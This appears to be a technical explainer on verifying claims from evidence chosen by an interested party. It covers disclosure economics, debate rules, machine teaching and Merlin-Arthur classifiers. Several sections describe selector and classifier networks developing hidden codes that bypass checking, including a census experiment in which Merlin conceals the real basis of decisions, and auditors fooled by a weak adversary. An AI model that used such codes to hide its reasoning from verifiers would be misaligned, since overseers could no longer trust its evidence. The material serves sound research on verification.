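When a claimant picks the evidence, its choice carries information about the features it left out, and a verifier that ignores this will misread the evidence. In the earlier coin example, one head picked from ten tosses gave the verifier almost no information. But if the verifier knows how the selector chooses, four selected observations can be more informative than four random ones.

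### Bayes' rule with the selection rule included

Let σ(S | x) be the probability that the selector shows the features in S when the full case is x. After seeing S and the values x_S, the verifier should believe

p(y | S, x_S) ∝ p(y) Σ p(x | y) σ(S | x)

where the sum runs over every full case x that agrees with the values on show. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule leaves σ out. This does no harm when σ is the same for every case in the sum, which is true of random selection and of a verifier that chooses from what it has already seen. A selector that inspects the hidden values first has a σ that differs from case to case, so it doesn't cancel.

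Suppose ten independent readings bear on a claim that is equally likely beforehand to be true or false. Each reading is favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The verifier sees four of the readings, three favourable and one unfavourable.

If the four readings were picked at random, each favourable one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. Three favourable readings and one unfavourable reading give odds of (7/3)² = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. If the claimant picked them, it would have included a fourth favourable reading had there been one, so only three of the ten are favourable. The odds are then (3/7)⁴ = 0.034, and the probability is 3%. If the critic picked them, it would have included a second unfavourable reading had there been one, so the other nine are all favourable. The odds are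 then (7/3)⁸, or about 879, and the probability is 99.9%.

| Readings shown | Chance picked | Claimant picked | Critic picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 favourable | 97% | 74% | 99.98% |
| 3 favourable, 1 unfavourable | 84% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 2 favourable, 2 unfavourable | 50% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 16% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 4 unfavourable | 3% | 0.02% | 26% |

These figures assume that a selector with several equally good readings picks among them at random, so their positions carry no information.

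### Ten readings, four shown

The verifier accepts the claim if it is more likely true than false and rejects it otherwise, including when the two are equally likely. K is the number of favourable readings among the ten.

With four random readings, the verifier accepts when at least three are favourable. It accepts a true claim with probability 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652 and a false one with probability 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084. It therefore rejects a false claim with probability 0.916, and its accuracy is the average of 0.652 and 0.916, which is 0.78.

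When the claimant chooses the evidence but the verifier reads it as random, the claimant needs only three favourable readings in the whole set (K ≥ 3) to have the claim accepted. This condition holds for 99.8% of true claims but also for 61.7% of false ones, so accuracy falls to 0.69. A verifier that accounts for the selection accepts only when all four chosen readings are favourable, which requires K ≥ 4. It accepts 98.9% of true claims and 35.0% of false ones, so its accuracy is 0.82.

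Finally, suppose the claimant and the critic each choose two readings. The claimant can show two favourable readings whenever K is at least 2, and the critic can show two unfavourable ones whenever K is at most 8. When both conditions hold, the verifier sees a tie. This happens 85% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The verifier accepts only when K is 9 or 10, which happens for 14.9% of true claims and almost no false ones. Its accuracy is 0.57.

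| Readings the verifier sees | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, picked by chance | 65% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Four, picked by the claimant and read as random | 99.8% | 38% | 0.69 |
| Four, picked by the claimant and read as selected | 99% | 65% | 0.82 |
| Two picked by the claimant, two by the critic | 15% | 99.99% | 0.57 |
| All ten | 85% | 95% | 0.90 |

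Selected evidence is better than random evidence here because the verifier can use it to infer something about readings it never sees. From four random readings, the verifier learns only those four values, whereas four favourable readings from a claimant prove that K is at least 4. If the budget were five, the verifier could demand five favourable readings. The claimant could supply them exactly when K is at least 5, so the verifier would be as accurate as if it had seen all ten readings.

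Letting a critic choose opposing evidence loses information here because every K from 2 to 8 produces the same tied display. Accepting ties would not help, since the verifier would then accept nearly all the false claims instead of rejecting most of the true ones. Interpreting the display better would not help either, because a tie leaves the odds exactly even. The claimant and critic would need eight readings, four each, to match the 0.82 that the claimant achieves alone with four.

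Assuming that the claimant always selects the evidence is no safer than taking the evidence at face value. A verifier that wrongly treats four random readings as the claimant's selection accepts only 24% of true claims, and its accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.62. The verifier has to know, or learn in training, which rule produced the evidence.

The verifier also has to know how many readings the claimant chose from. With a pool of twenty instead of ten, the claimant can find four favourable readings for 89% of false claims, and even a verifier that allows for this is right only 55% of the time. With a pool of seven, it is right 87% of the time. A verifier facing ten readings can therefore raise its accuracy from 82% to 87% by announcing in advance that all four must come from the first seven. This helps because four favourable readings are a majority of seven but not of ten.

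### Why silence can give a seller away

Economists have asked whether an interested party would ever volunteer bad news. The best-known answer is the *unravelling* argument. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller whose closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, need not state it, and cannot lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should expect no apples. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to state the exact number.

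Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data and may be as vague as he likes but may not lie. He can always prove exactly what he has, so he never makes a report that leaves the product looking worse than the data do. A buyer who knows how the salesman reports is right on average, so if some reports made the product look better than the data do, others would have to make it look worse. Since the salesman never makes those, every report leads the buyer to the estimate that the data support.

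The argument holds only if the buyer knows what information the seller has and which direction the seller wants to push the decision, and if disclosure is verifiable and nearly free. Grossman notes that a doctor might have to teach a patient four years of medical school before the patient could appreciate the doctor's research on ulcers. A weak verifier is often in the patient's position. A claimant's silence then proves little, because even an honest claimant with good evidence could not have conveyed it.

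A query budget prevents full disclosure even when the other conditions hold. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every other observation is no better than the worst one reported. The verifier in the ten-readings example used this reasoning to conclude from three favourable readings and one unfavourable one that seven of the ten were unfavourable. The proof assumes that the observations are independent given the product's quality, that more favourable observations always indicate higher quality, and that the buyer knows N.

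If the verifier doesn't know N, a claimant can pass off a selection as everything it has. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a court case in which the evidence may consist of one piece or two. A party that reports one piece may be hiding a second or may have nothing else to report. The court can't treat silence as an admission, because honest parties are sometimes silent too. A verifier could face a similar problem with an AI claimant if it doesn't know how many documents the AI searched or how many experiments it ran.

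### When the best readings are the most informative

Whether a selected sample is more useful than a random one also depends on how the noise in the readings is distributed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares n random readings with the n highest of k readings. Each reading is the true quantity plus independent noise, and the evaluator knows k and the distribution of the noise.

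Picking the highest readings raises the values the evaluator sees and changes how widely they spread. The higher values do no damage because the evaluator can raise its threshold to compensate, so whether selection helps depends on the spread. For a single reading with noise distribution F, more selection always helps if −log F is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards) and always hurts if −log F is log-convex. Selection therefore helps with normal and logistic noise and hurts with exponential noise. The Gumbel distribution is on the boundary, because its shape stays the same however many readings the selector chooses from. Roughly, selection helps when very large errors are rarer than under a Gumbel distribution, since the highest readings then cluster together. For samples of more than one reading, Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result under a stronger condition, which all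 four of these distributions satisfy.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the true quantity is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The verifier sees one reading and uses the best threshold for the way that reading was picked.

| Noise | Random reading | Claimant shows the highest of ten | Critic shows the lowest of ten |
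|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Exponential | 0.82 | 0.69 | Above 0.999 |

Exponential noise only pushes a reading up, so the highest of ten readings is mostly error and the lowest is very close to the truth. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that picking the highest and picking the lowest cannot both be harmful for every decision. Drawing two readings and showing the higher or the lower at random is the same as showing one random reading. Telling the verifier which of the two it received can only help. So for any given decision, one of the two selections must be at least as good as a random reading.

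With normal noise, the verifier learns the true quantity almost exactly as the pool grows without limit. The pass-or-fail readings become less informative as the pool grows, because a big enough pool always contains four passes. A claimant with a huge pool is therefore less of a threat when readings are graded and extreme errors are very rare, but only if the verifier knows the pool's size and the distribution of the errors, and in practice it may know neither.

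These results also depend on the claimant showing its highest readings, as a biased selector does in equilibrium in Di Tillio and colleagues' model. *Selected Facts* analyses a different model, in which the sender always wants approval and the receiver wants to approve only if the average of several aspects is high enough. In the sender's best equilibrium, the sender does not always reveal its strongest fact, so the receiver must also allow for understatement.

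### Adding a party with the opposite interest

Reading one party's selection takes a lot of knowledge, but an opponent might supply what the verifier lacks. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For a decision-maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough. It can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

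Opposed interests guarantee that one side wants to reveal each fact, but the budget may not allow it. In the example with ten readings and no limit, the claimant would show every favourable reading and the critic every unfavourable one. A verifier that only counted them would be right 90% of the time, even if it knew nothing about selection. When each side can show only two readings, accuracy drops to 57%.

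An opponent can also attack the evidence instead of adding to it. In Fluet and Lanzi's court model, a cross-examiner tries to show that the other side withheld something, using questions that sometimes make an honest witness look dishonest. For given evidence, cross-examination alone does not make wrong verdicts rarer, but shifts some of them from favouring the witness's side to favouring the cross-examiner's. Parties who expect cross-examination also put less effort into gathering evidence, so verdicts get worse overall. If the witness's own side can then ask further questions, errors for given evidence become rarer than with no examination. This result assumes that neither examiner can expose withholding with certainty and that both face the same limits. It suggests that a debate protocol should let a claimant answer a critic's challenge, even though the answer uses part of the budget.

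### Five aspects and two arguments

In the ten-readings example, the verifier learned nothing from *which* readings each side showed. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that opposition becomes more useful when the verifier attaches meaning to that choice. In its example, a case has five aspects, each of which supports either the claimant or the critic, and the right verdict follows the majority. Both sides know all five aspects, but the debate has room for only two arguments in total, and each argument must truthfully reveal one aspect that supports the speaker. The verifier fixes its rule for reaching a verdict before the debate, and the best rule is the one that produces the fewest wrong verdicts across the 32 possible cases.

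A verifier that lets each side reveal one of five aspects, then counts how many support each side, gets a tie in 30 of the 32 cases. If it rejects the claim when there is a tie, it is wrong in the 15 cases where three or four aspects support the claimant, while some other rules make far fewer mistakes.

| Procedure | When the claimant wins | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant reveals two aspects | It shows any two | 10 |
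| Claimant reveals two aspects | It shows two with consecutive numbers | 5 |
| Claimant reveals two aspects | It shows two from {1, 2, 3} or both of {4, 5} | 4 (the minimum) |
| Both reveal one at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Claimant reveals one, then the critic replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

The third rule works because whenever three or more aspects support the claimant, at least two of them are in the same group. The rule gives the wrong result only when exactly two aspects support the claimant and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases.

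The best debate rule specifies which replies defeat each opening argument:

| Claimant reveals | Critic wins by revealing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the claimant reveals aspect 1 and the critic answers with aspect 3. Each side has revealed one aspect, but the critic would have revealed aspect 2 if it could, so its reply implies that aspect 2 also supports the claimant. The claimant then has two aspects and needs one of the remaining two, which gives it a 75% chance of being right. The rule still fails in three cases. The claimant wins wrongly when only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, support it, and loses wrongly when exactly 1, 3 and 5 do.

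People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals, in which an opponent has shown that standards fell in Bangkok. Offered equally good counterevidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, half of the 38 students chose Manila as the strongest reply, although its location has no bearing on the question. The finding is suggestive, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

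Debate has a small advantage in this model, and that advantage depends on an intricate rule. If the verifier can only distinguish cities in the Far East from the others, the best debate rule requires the critic to reply with a city from the same group, and it produces seven wrong verdicts. The single-speaker rule that produces four wrong verdicts can be stated using only that distinction. A verifier that cannot carry out a fine-grained rule may therefore do better with one claimant and a well-chosen standard of proof than with two opposing parties choosing the evidence.

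Changing what the parties may say makes a larger difference. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a procedure in which the claimant lists three aspects that it says are in its favour, and the critic wins only by proving that one of them is not. This produces no wrong verdicts and requires at most one piece of evidence. With the ten readings, the claimant would have to name six favourable ones, and the critic could show that one of them is not. The claimant would then win exactly when K is at least 6, and the verifier would look at one reading but be as accurate as if it had seen all ten. But this would no longer be an evidence-only debate, because the claimant's list may be false.

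### Checking one part of what the claimant says

A verifier without a critic has to test such statements itself. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who knows two aspects of a case and may say anything about them. The listener can check one aspect, and the check always reveals its true value. The speaker wants the listener to accept whether or not the facts justify it, and the listener can punish a lie only by refusing.

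Suppose that each of the two aspects is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the claim deserves acceptance if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check one number and accept if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong in 1/4 of cases. If the listener instead lets the speaker choose which number to check, and accepts if it is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6. No other rule does better. The speaker's choice helps because the speaker knows which evidence is strong, and the higher threshold adjusts for the speaker's freedom to choose.

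The proof that 1/6 is the minimum rests on what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Take a case that deserves acceptance and two that do not, one sharing the good case's first aspect and the other its second. Speakers in both bad cases can claim to be in the good one, and whichever aspect the listener checks, the speaker whose case shares it passes. Refusing everyone means rejecting the good case. So under any rule, the error probabilities for the three cases add up to at least 1. For two aspects and one check, the best rule never has an error rate above 1/3, however the cases are distributed.

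Whether the speaker should choose what the listener checks depends on the claim. Letting the speaker choose can be optimal when higher values always favour acceptance, as with the two numbers. Letting the speaker choose works less well when the claim is about how the aspects fit together. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, the best fixed rule gives the wrong verdict in 2 of the 9 possible cases. If the lawyer must first state both testimonies and the judge then questions one witness at random, the expected number of wrong verdicts falls to 1.5. The lawyer doesn't know which witness the judge will question, so can't tailor the false part of the story to the check.

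The same method is more accurate than every use of four readings so far. The verifier requires the claimant to name six readings that it says are favourable, opens four of the six at random, and accepts the claim only if all four are favourable. A claimant with only five favourable readings must include an unfavourable one, and escapes detection one time in three. With four favourable readings, it escapes one time in fifteen. The verifier accepts 89% of true claims and 9% of false ones, for an accuracy of just under 0.90, about half a percentage point below what it would achieve by seeing all ten readings. Accuracy was 0.82 when the claimant alone chose which four to show. The gain requires the claimant to commit to its list before it learns which readings the verifier will open.

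## A helpful selector, and a deceiver to keep it honest: Merlin-Arthur classifiers

The claimant in the last section benefits from being believed whether or not it is right, so the verifier needs a strict rule for reading its evidence. A helper, by contrast, gains only when the verifier gets the answer right. In the best case, a helper can reduce the number of observations from a thousand to two.

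### Two examples instead of ten

*Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use the example of a learner trying to locate a threshold on a line from 0 to 1 to within a distance ε. Points below the threshold have a negative label, and all others have a positive one.

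Random examples place the threshold only between the highest negative point and the lowest positive point. With n random points, neighbours are about 1/n apart, so narrowing that interval to ε takes on the order of 1/ε points. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same rate as a lower bound. A learner that chooses its own points can query the middle of the remaining interval each time, which takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. A teacher needs only two points, one on each side of the threshold and at most ε apart.

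| Precision wanted (ε) | Random examples | Learner's own queries | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | About 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

The teacher's two examples also prove the answer, so the learner doesn't have to trust the teacher. Suppose a machine's log has one entry per day, and a claimant reports that a lasting fault began on day 640. A normal entry for day 639 and a faulty one for day 640 prove the claim. The verifier can pick those two entries itself once the claimant has named the day.

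An attacker who wants the learner to reach a wrong answer must choose examples that lead there, just as a teacher chooses examples that lead to the right one. If the threshold is at 0.15, the attacker can show the genuine points 0.1 and 0.9, and a learner that guesses the midpoint will answer 0.5. A learner can avoid this mistake by reporting only what the examples prove, which is that the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.9, although it then learns little.

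Some facts take many examples to prove even with a perfect teacher. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class of concepts as the number of examples that a teacher needs for the hardest concept in the class. The examples must leave only one concept that agrees with all of them:

TD(C) = max over concepts c of (the length of the shortest example sequence that only c fits)

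Suppose that at most one of 36 cells is faulty. If cell 17 is faulty, the teacher only has to show cell 17. If no cell is faulty, the teacher has to show all 36, because any hidden cell could be the faulty one. A helper with a budget of four cells can therefore prove that a fault exists, but not that there is none. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show how large the teaching dimension can be, and they prove that removing the one hard concept, here the case with no fault, reduces it to 1.

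Goldman and Kearns also require the examples to work for every learner whose answer fits them. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of examples identifies the concept, regardless of how the examples are labeled. Goldman and Kearns describe a different remedy from Jackson and Tomkins's *A Computational Model of Teaching*, in which the teacher may tailor its examples to one learner, but that learner must never output an answer that contradicts the examples, even if an adversarial teacher chooses them. The teacher still has to rule out every other concept.

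### A code that carries the answer

Neural networks can develop such a code without anyone intending it. If one network selects features, another classifies from them, and both are rewarded for accuracy, then training rewards any code that raises accuracy. In the earlier boat-and-island example, the code uses sea to stand for boats and sky for islands.

Suppose there are 50 boat pictures and 50 island pictures, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Arthur can then draw different conclusions from a patch of sea, depending on whether he considers the patch itself or Merlin's decision to show it.

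| What Arthur knows | Pictures that fit | Boats among them | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture contains sea | 100 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Merlin chose to show sea | 50 | 50 | 0 bits |

Arthur gets the whole bit from Merlin's choice of patch, not from the patch itself. He has therefore checked nothing, since Merlin could have told him the class instead. The code does no harm as long as Merlin is right and honest, but if Arthur could count on that, he wouldn't need to look at evidence.

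Wäldchen and colleagues measure how much of Arthur's success must come from a code. They compare the uncertainty that the feature z leaves on its own with the most uncertainty that Arthur could have at his observed error rate P_e:

I_coop = max(0, H(class | picture contains z) − H_b(P_e) − P_e log₂(|C| − 1))

Here |C| is the number of classes, and H_b(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With five equally likely digits, a patch that is equally common in all of them leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If Arthur is still wrong only 5% of the time, he has at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty left on average, so at least 1.94 bits must have come from Merlin's choice.

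Merlin and Arthur did develop codes when trained together on the handwritten digits 1 to 5. When Merlin could show only a few pixels, the pixels became less informative but Arthur's error rate stayed low. Adding Morgana pushed I_coop to zero even with few pixels, and Arthur then made more errors in those cases. Much of his earlier accuracy with few pixels had therefore come from the code.

### How a deceiver breaks the code

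A Merlin-Arthur classifier discourages such codes by also training Arthur on features from Morgana, without telling him which selector sent them. (In a debate, both selectors act in the same case.)

If Arthur starts with the sea-and-sky code, Morgana can easily fool him. After enough mistakes, he learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin's patches then no longer work, so he has to use features that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as hulls and palm trees. As the blog post *Interactive Classification 2* explains, a feature unrelated to the class also appears in pictures of the other class, where Morgana can use it.

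The "don't know" answer makes this possible. If Arthur had to name a class for every selection, he would have to label a patch of sky either "boat" or "island", and Morgana could fool him by selecting that patch in pictures of the other class.

During training, Arthur minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana

L_Merlin is low when Arthur gives the correct class a high probability on Merlin's features. L_Morgana is low when he gives a high combined probability to the correct class and "don't know" on Morgana's features. Setting γ to 0 removes Morgana from his training. Wäldchen and colleagues use values above 0.5 because they want high soundness.

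This setup closely matches the task of checking a claim. A claimant has Merlin's goal if the claim is true and Morgana's if it is false. Arthur doesn't know which he faces, just as a verifier doesn't know whether the claim is true. So completeness estimates how often he would accept a true claim, and soundness estimates how often a false one would fail. With more than two classes, Morgana may steer Arthur toward any wrong class, so she has more freedom than a claimant committed to one false answer.

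### From test scores to informative features

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if Arthur scores well with both selectors, Merlin's features must be real evidence. Their theorem covers two classes and uses the completeness error ε_c (1 minus completeness) and the soundness error ε_s (1 minus soundness). For each error, it takes the larger of the two classes' values.

They measure the quality of the evidence by its *average precision*:

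Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x ) ]

For each picture y, Merlin chooses a feature M(y). The precision of that feature is the probability that a picture x, drawn at random from all pictures containing the feature, belongs to the same class as y. Pr(M) is the average precision over all pictures y. A patch of sea has a precision of 1/2 and a hull has a precision of 1. The calculation does not depend on Merlin's reasons for choosing the feature, so a code cannot raise the result.

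Average precision also limits the remaining uncertainty about the class. Given Merlin's features, the conditional entropy of the class is on average at most H_b(Pr(M)), so the features carry at least H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)) bits of information about the class.

Measuring precision directly is difficult, because a feature large enough to identify the class may occur only once in a dataset. The theorem gives a lower limit instead:

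Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B))

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The *relative success rate* α compares Morgana's searching ability with Merlin's. The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ measures how much stronger the evidence from a group of features can look than the evidence its individual features provide.

The formula's derivation starts with the set of features Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a picture shows a boat. At least a share 1 − ε_c of boat pictures contain one of them. If an island picture contains one, Morgana could show it to Arthur and he would answer "boat". A perfect Morgana would always do this, so at most a share ε_s of island pictures contain one. The features as a group are therefore strong evidence for boats. Dividing ε_s by α corrects for the times a weaker Morgana fails to find such a feature, and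 multiplying by κ turns the result about the group into one about individual features.

With two equally large classes, a completeness error of 5%, a soundness error of 1%, and κ and α both equal to 1, the fraction is 0.01 / (0.95 + 0.01) = 0.0104. Average precision is then at least 0.95 − 0.0104, or 94.0%. At most 0.33 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the features carry at least 0.67 bits. Other values give much weaker guarantees:

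| ε_s | κ | α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 94.0% | 0.67 bits |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 85.5% | 0.40 bits |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 43.7% | None |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 85.5% | 0.40 bits |

The guarantee in the third row is below the 50% that completely uninformative features would reach. In every row, the guarantee is for average precision, so individual cases can be worse. For example, an average precision of 94% ensures only that Merlin's feature has a precision of 80% or more in at least 70% of cases.

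The guarantee is also weaker when one class is much more common than the other, as when most claims are true. With nine boats for every island, the second row's limit falls only slightly, from 85.5% to 84.6%. But uninformative features would already have an average precision of 82%, and the class starts with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the formula guarantees no information.

### Features that are evidence only as a group

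Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a dataset of 14 images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. The second class is the reverse, with one fruit in each of six images and all six fish in the seventh.

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 images. It fails for the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so it is no evidence for either.

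The calculation of κ uses only the images that contain a fish. A given fish appears in one in six of these images in the first class and in all of them in the second, where the only such image is the crowded one, so the ratio of the two shares is 6. In the full definition, κ is the largest such ratio over all groups of features, averaged over the images that contain them.

The test scores become more misleading as the groups grow. With 999 fish and 999 fruits, Arthur is right on 99.9% of images with Merlin's help, and Morgana fools him on only 0.1%. Someone who looked only at these two scores would conclude that the evidence was excellent, but the features still have a precision of 1/2. The theorem still holds, because κ is 999 and it guarantees a precision of only 49.9%.

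κ can never exceed the number of different features available to Merlin in one case. For four cells out of 36, that number is 58,905. To guarantee a precision of 85.5% from this limit alone, with ε_c at 5% and α at 1, Morgana would have to fail on all but 1.7 images in a million. If Merlin may only show a block of two by two cells, there are just 25 blocks to choose from, and a soundness error of 0.4% gives the same guarantee. A designer can therefore strengthen the guarantee by restricting what Merlin may show, though a single block may not contain enough evidence to identify the class.

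Wäldchen and colleagues expect κ to matter less in practice than this limit suggests, because Merlin and Arthur would have to learn a code spread over many features from the training images, and that code would also have to work on new images. They also conjecture that finding a suitable group of features would be computationally hard for Merlin. However, they have no way to confirm that a given dataset has a small κ.

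A second theorem does not depend on κ but assumes that Morgana plays perfectly. If Arthur fails on at most a share ε of cases against her best play, then all of Merlin's features have a precision of 1 on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the cases. In the fish example, this subset is the 12 images with a single item. The guarantee is useful to a user who meets cases at random, but a claimant who chooses the cases could bring only the two crowded images.

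### When Morgana searches less well than Merlin

The first theorem helps even when Morgana is imperfect, provided she finds the features Merlin uses about as often as he does. α measures this using only pictures that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of a given class. For each class, Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of that class where it is false is divided by Merlin's rate where it is true. α is the lower of the two classes' ratios.

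A low α can make a worthless verifier look safe. Suppose every image has exactly one four-cell selection that makes Arthur name the wrong class, and Merlin always finds and uses that selection in images of the other class. If Morgana tries 1,000 of the 58,905 selections at random, she finds it 1.7% of the time. The measured soundness is therefore 98.3%, although a perfect Morgana would fool Arthur every time. Here α is 0.017, so ε_s / α is 1, and the theorem guarantees a precision of only 50%, even if completeness is perfect and κ is 1. This low guarantee is correct, but calculating it requires knowing α.

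A small query budget makes this problem easier because there are fewer selections to search. A small classifier can evaluate all 58,905 selections for an image, which removes any doubt about Morgana's ability to search them. Wäldchen and colleagues make the same point about census records with 14 entries, where there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven.

With larger budgets, Morgana's task can be much harder than Merlin's even if both use the same algorithm. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, each image in the first class has only k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to s. Each has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero ones. Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels for the first class, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur checks whether the values add up to s or there are k + 1 pixels, and is always right.

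The k pixels are no evidence for the first class, since they also occur in the second. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s among all the others, which is the NP-hard *subset sum* problem. Merlin can find them easily because his images contain no other non-zero pixels. The example is artificial and needs pixel values with many digits, because with the usual 256 levels of grey a standard algorithm would find the pixels quickly.

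For an outside auditor, α depends on computing resources. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a company that uses a Merlin-Arthur classifier for hiring decisions, and an auditor who tests Arthur with her own Morgana. If this Morgana has less computing power than the company's Merlin, a good soundness score may only mean that Morgana's search was too weak.

### Digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They could estimate average precision directly because these images are simple enough that the same small feature occurs in several of them. For example, 13 images shared one feature that Merlin had selected for a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

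They calculated the theorem's limit assuming that κ and α were not extreme. The limit was always below the measured precision, which supports the assumption for these digits. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but fell sharply when he could show only a few. One reason was that Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when he saw very few pixels, and ε_c depends on the worse class. So this method's guarantee was weakest on the smallest budgets.

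The other experiment tested whether Merlin could hide the real reason for a decision. Arthur had to accept men and reject women from a single entry in each person's census record, and Merlin was penalized for showing the entry for sex. Without Morgana, a moderate penalty led Merlin to hide that entry and use a code, showing education for men and working hours for women. When the experiment included Morgana and required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the entry for sex despite the same penalty. With a higher penalty he hid it again, but Arthur's accuracy dropped to 45%, about the level of guessing.

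For this test, they had removed the entries for marital status and family relationship, which are closely linked to sex. When they put the two entries back, Arthur reached 71% under the high penalty, mostly because of the relationship entry. Morgana can break a code that Merlin invents, but she could not prevent this because the relationship entry is correlated with sex in the data and so is real evidence of it.

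The test scores may not apply to other data either. Wäldchen and colleagues add a term to both error rates for the difference between the test data and the cases Arthur will actually meet. They mention a well-known image collection in which water is a strong sign of a boat, although water often appears without boats in the world. A Merlin trained on that collection could show Arthur water as evidence of a boat, and Morgana would find few pictures of water without boats to fool him with.

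### Concepts instead of pixels

Selecting pixels works poorly on large, varied photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has Merlin and Morgana select concepts. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with 10,000 common phrases. Merlin or Morgana picks 32 of the phrases, and Arthur sees only the scores for those. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, another model describes the objects in 64 entries, and Merlin or Morgana picks 12.

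The table shows completeness and soundness for their method and for a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier that sees the whole picture.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% | 81.5% |
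| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% | 65.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% | 98.7% |

With pixels as evidence on CIFAR-100, Arthur was rarely fooled but could seldom identify the class, so the classifier was sound without being useful. The comparison between pixels and concepts is also uneven, because a pixel shows one point of the image, while CLIP computes each concept score from the whole image. With concepts, Arthur therefore sees 32 summaries of the image and has to trust CLIP, since his evidence is no longer genuine if the scores are wrong.

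Smaller budgets lowered completeness but hardly affected soundness. On ImageNet, completeness was 69.0% with 64 concepts, 64.6% with 16 and 56.0% with four, while soundness never fell below 99.8%. A classifier trained on all 10,000 concepts without either selector reached 77.1%. On CIFAR-100, completeness was 69.3% with four concepts.

Turan and colleagues also compare their method with *variational information pursuit*, in which the verifier chooses its own queries by information gain. The latter reached about 60% on CIFAR-100 using seven small image patches. They stress that this was not a controlled comparison, because image patches and concept scores are different kinds of evidence. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a helper chooses better than the verifier does.

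Their test of Morgana's contribution is more informative. When they trained Arthur without her (γ = 0), completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. With these datasets and 32 concepts, giving her even a small weight restored soundness to nearly its full value and left completeness almost unchanged. With the digits, however, Arthur made more mistakes once he could no longer rely on a code.

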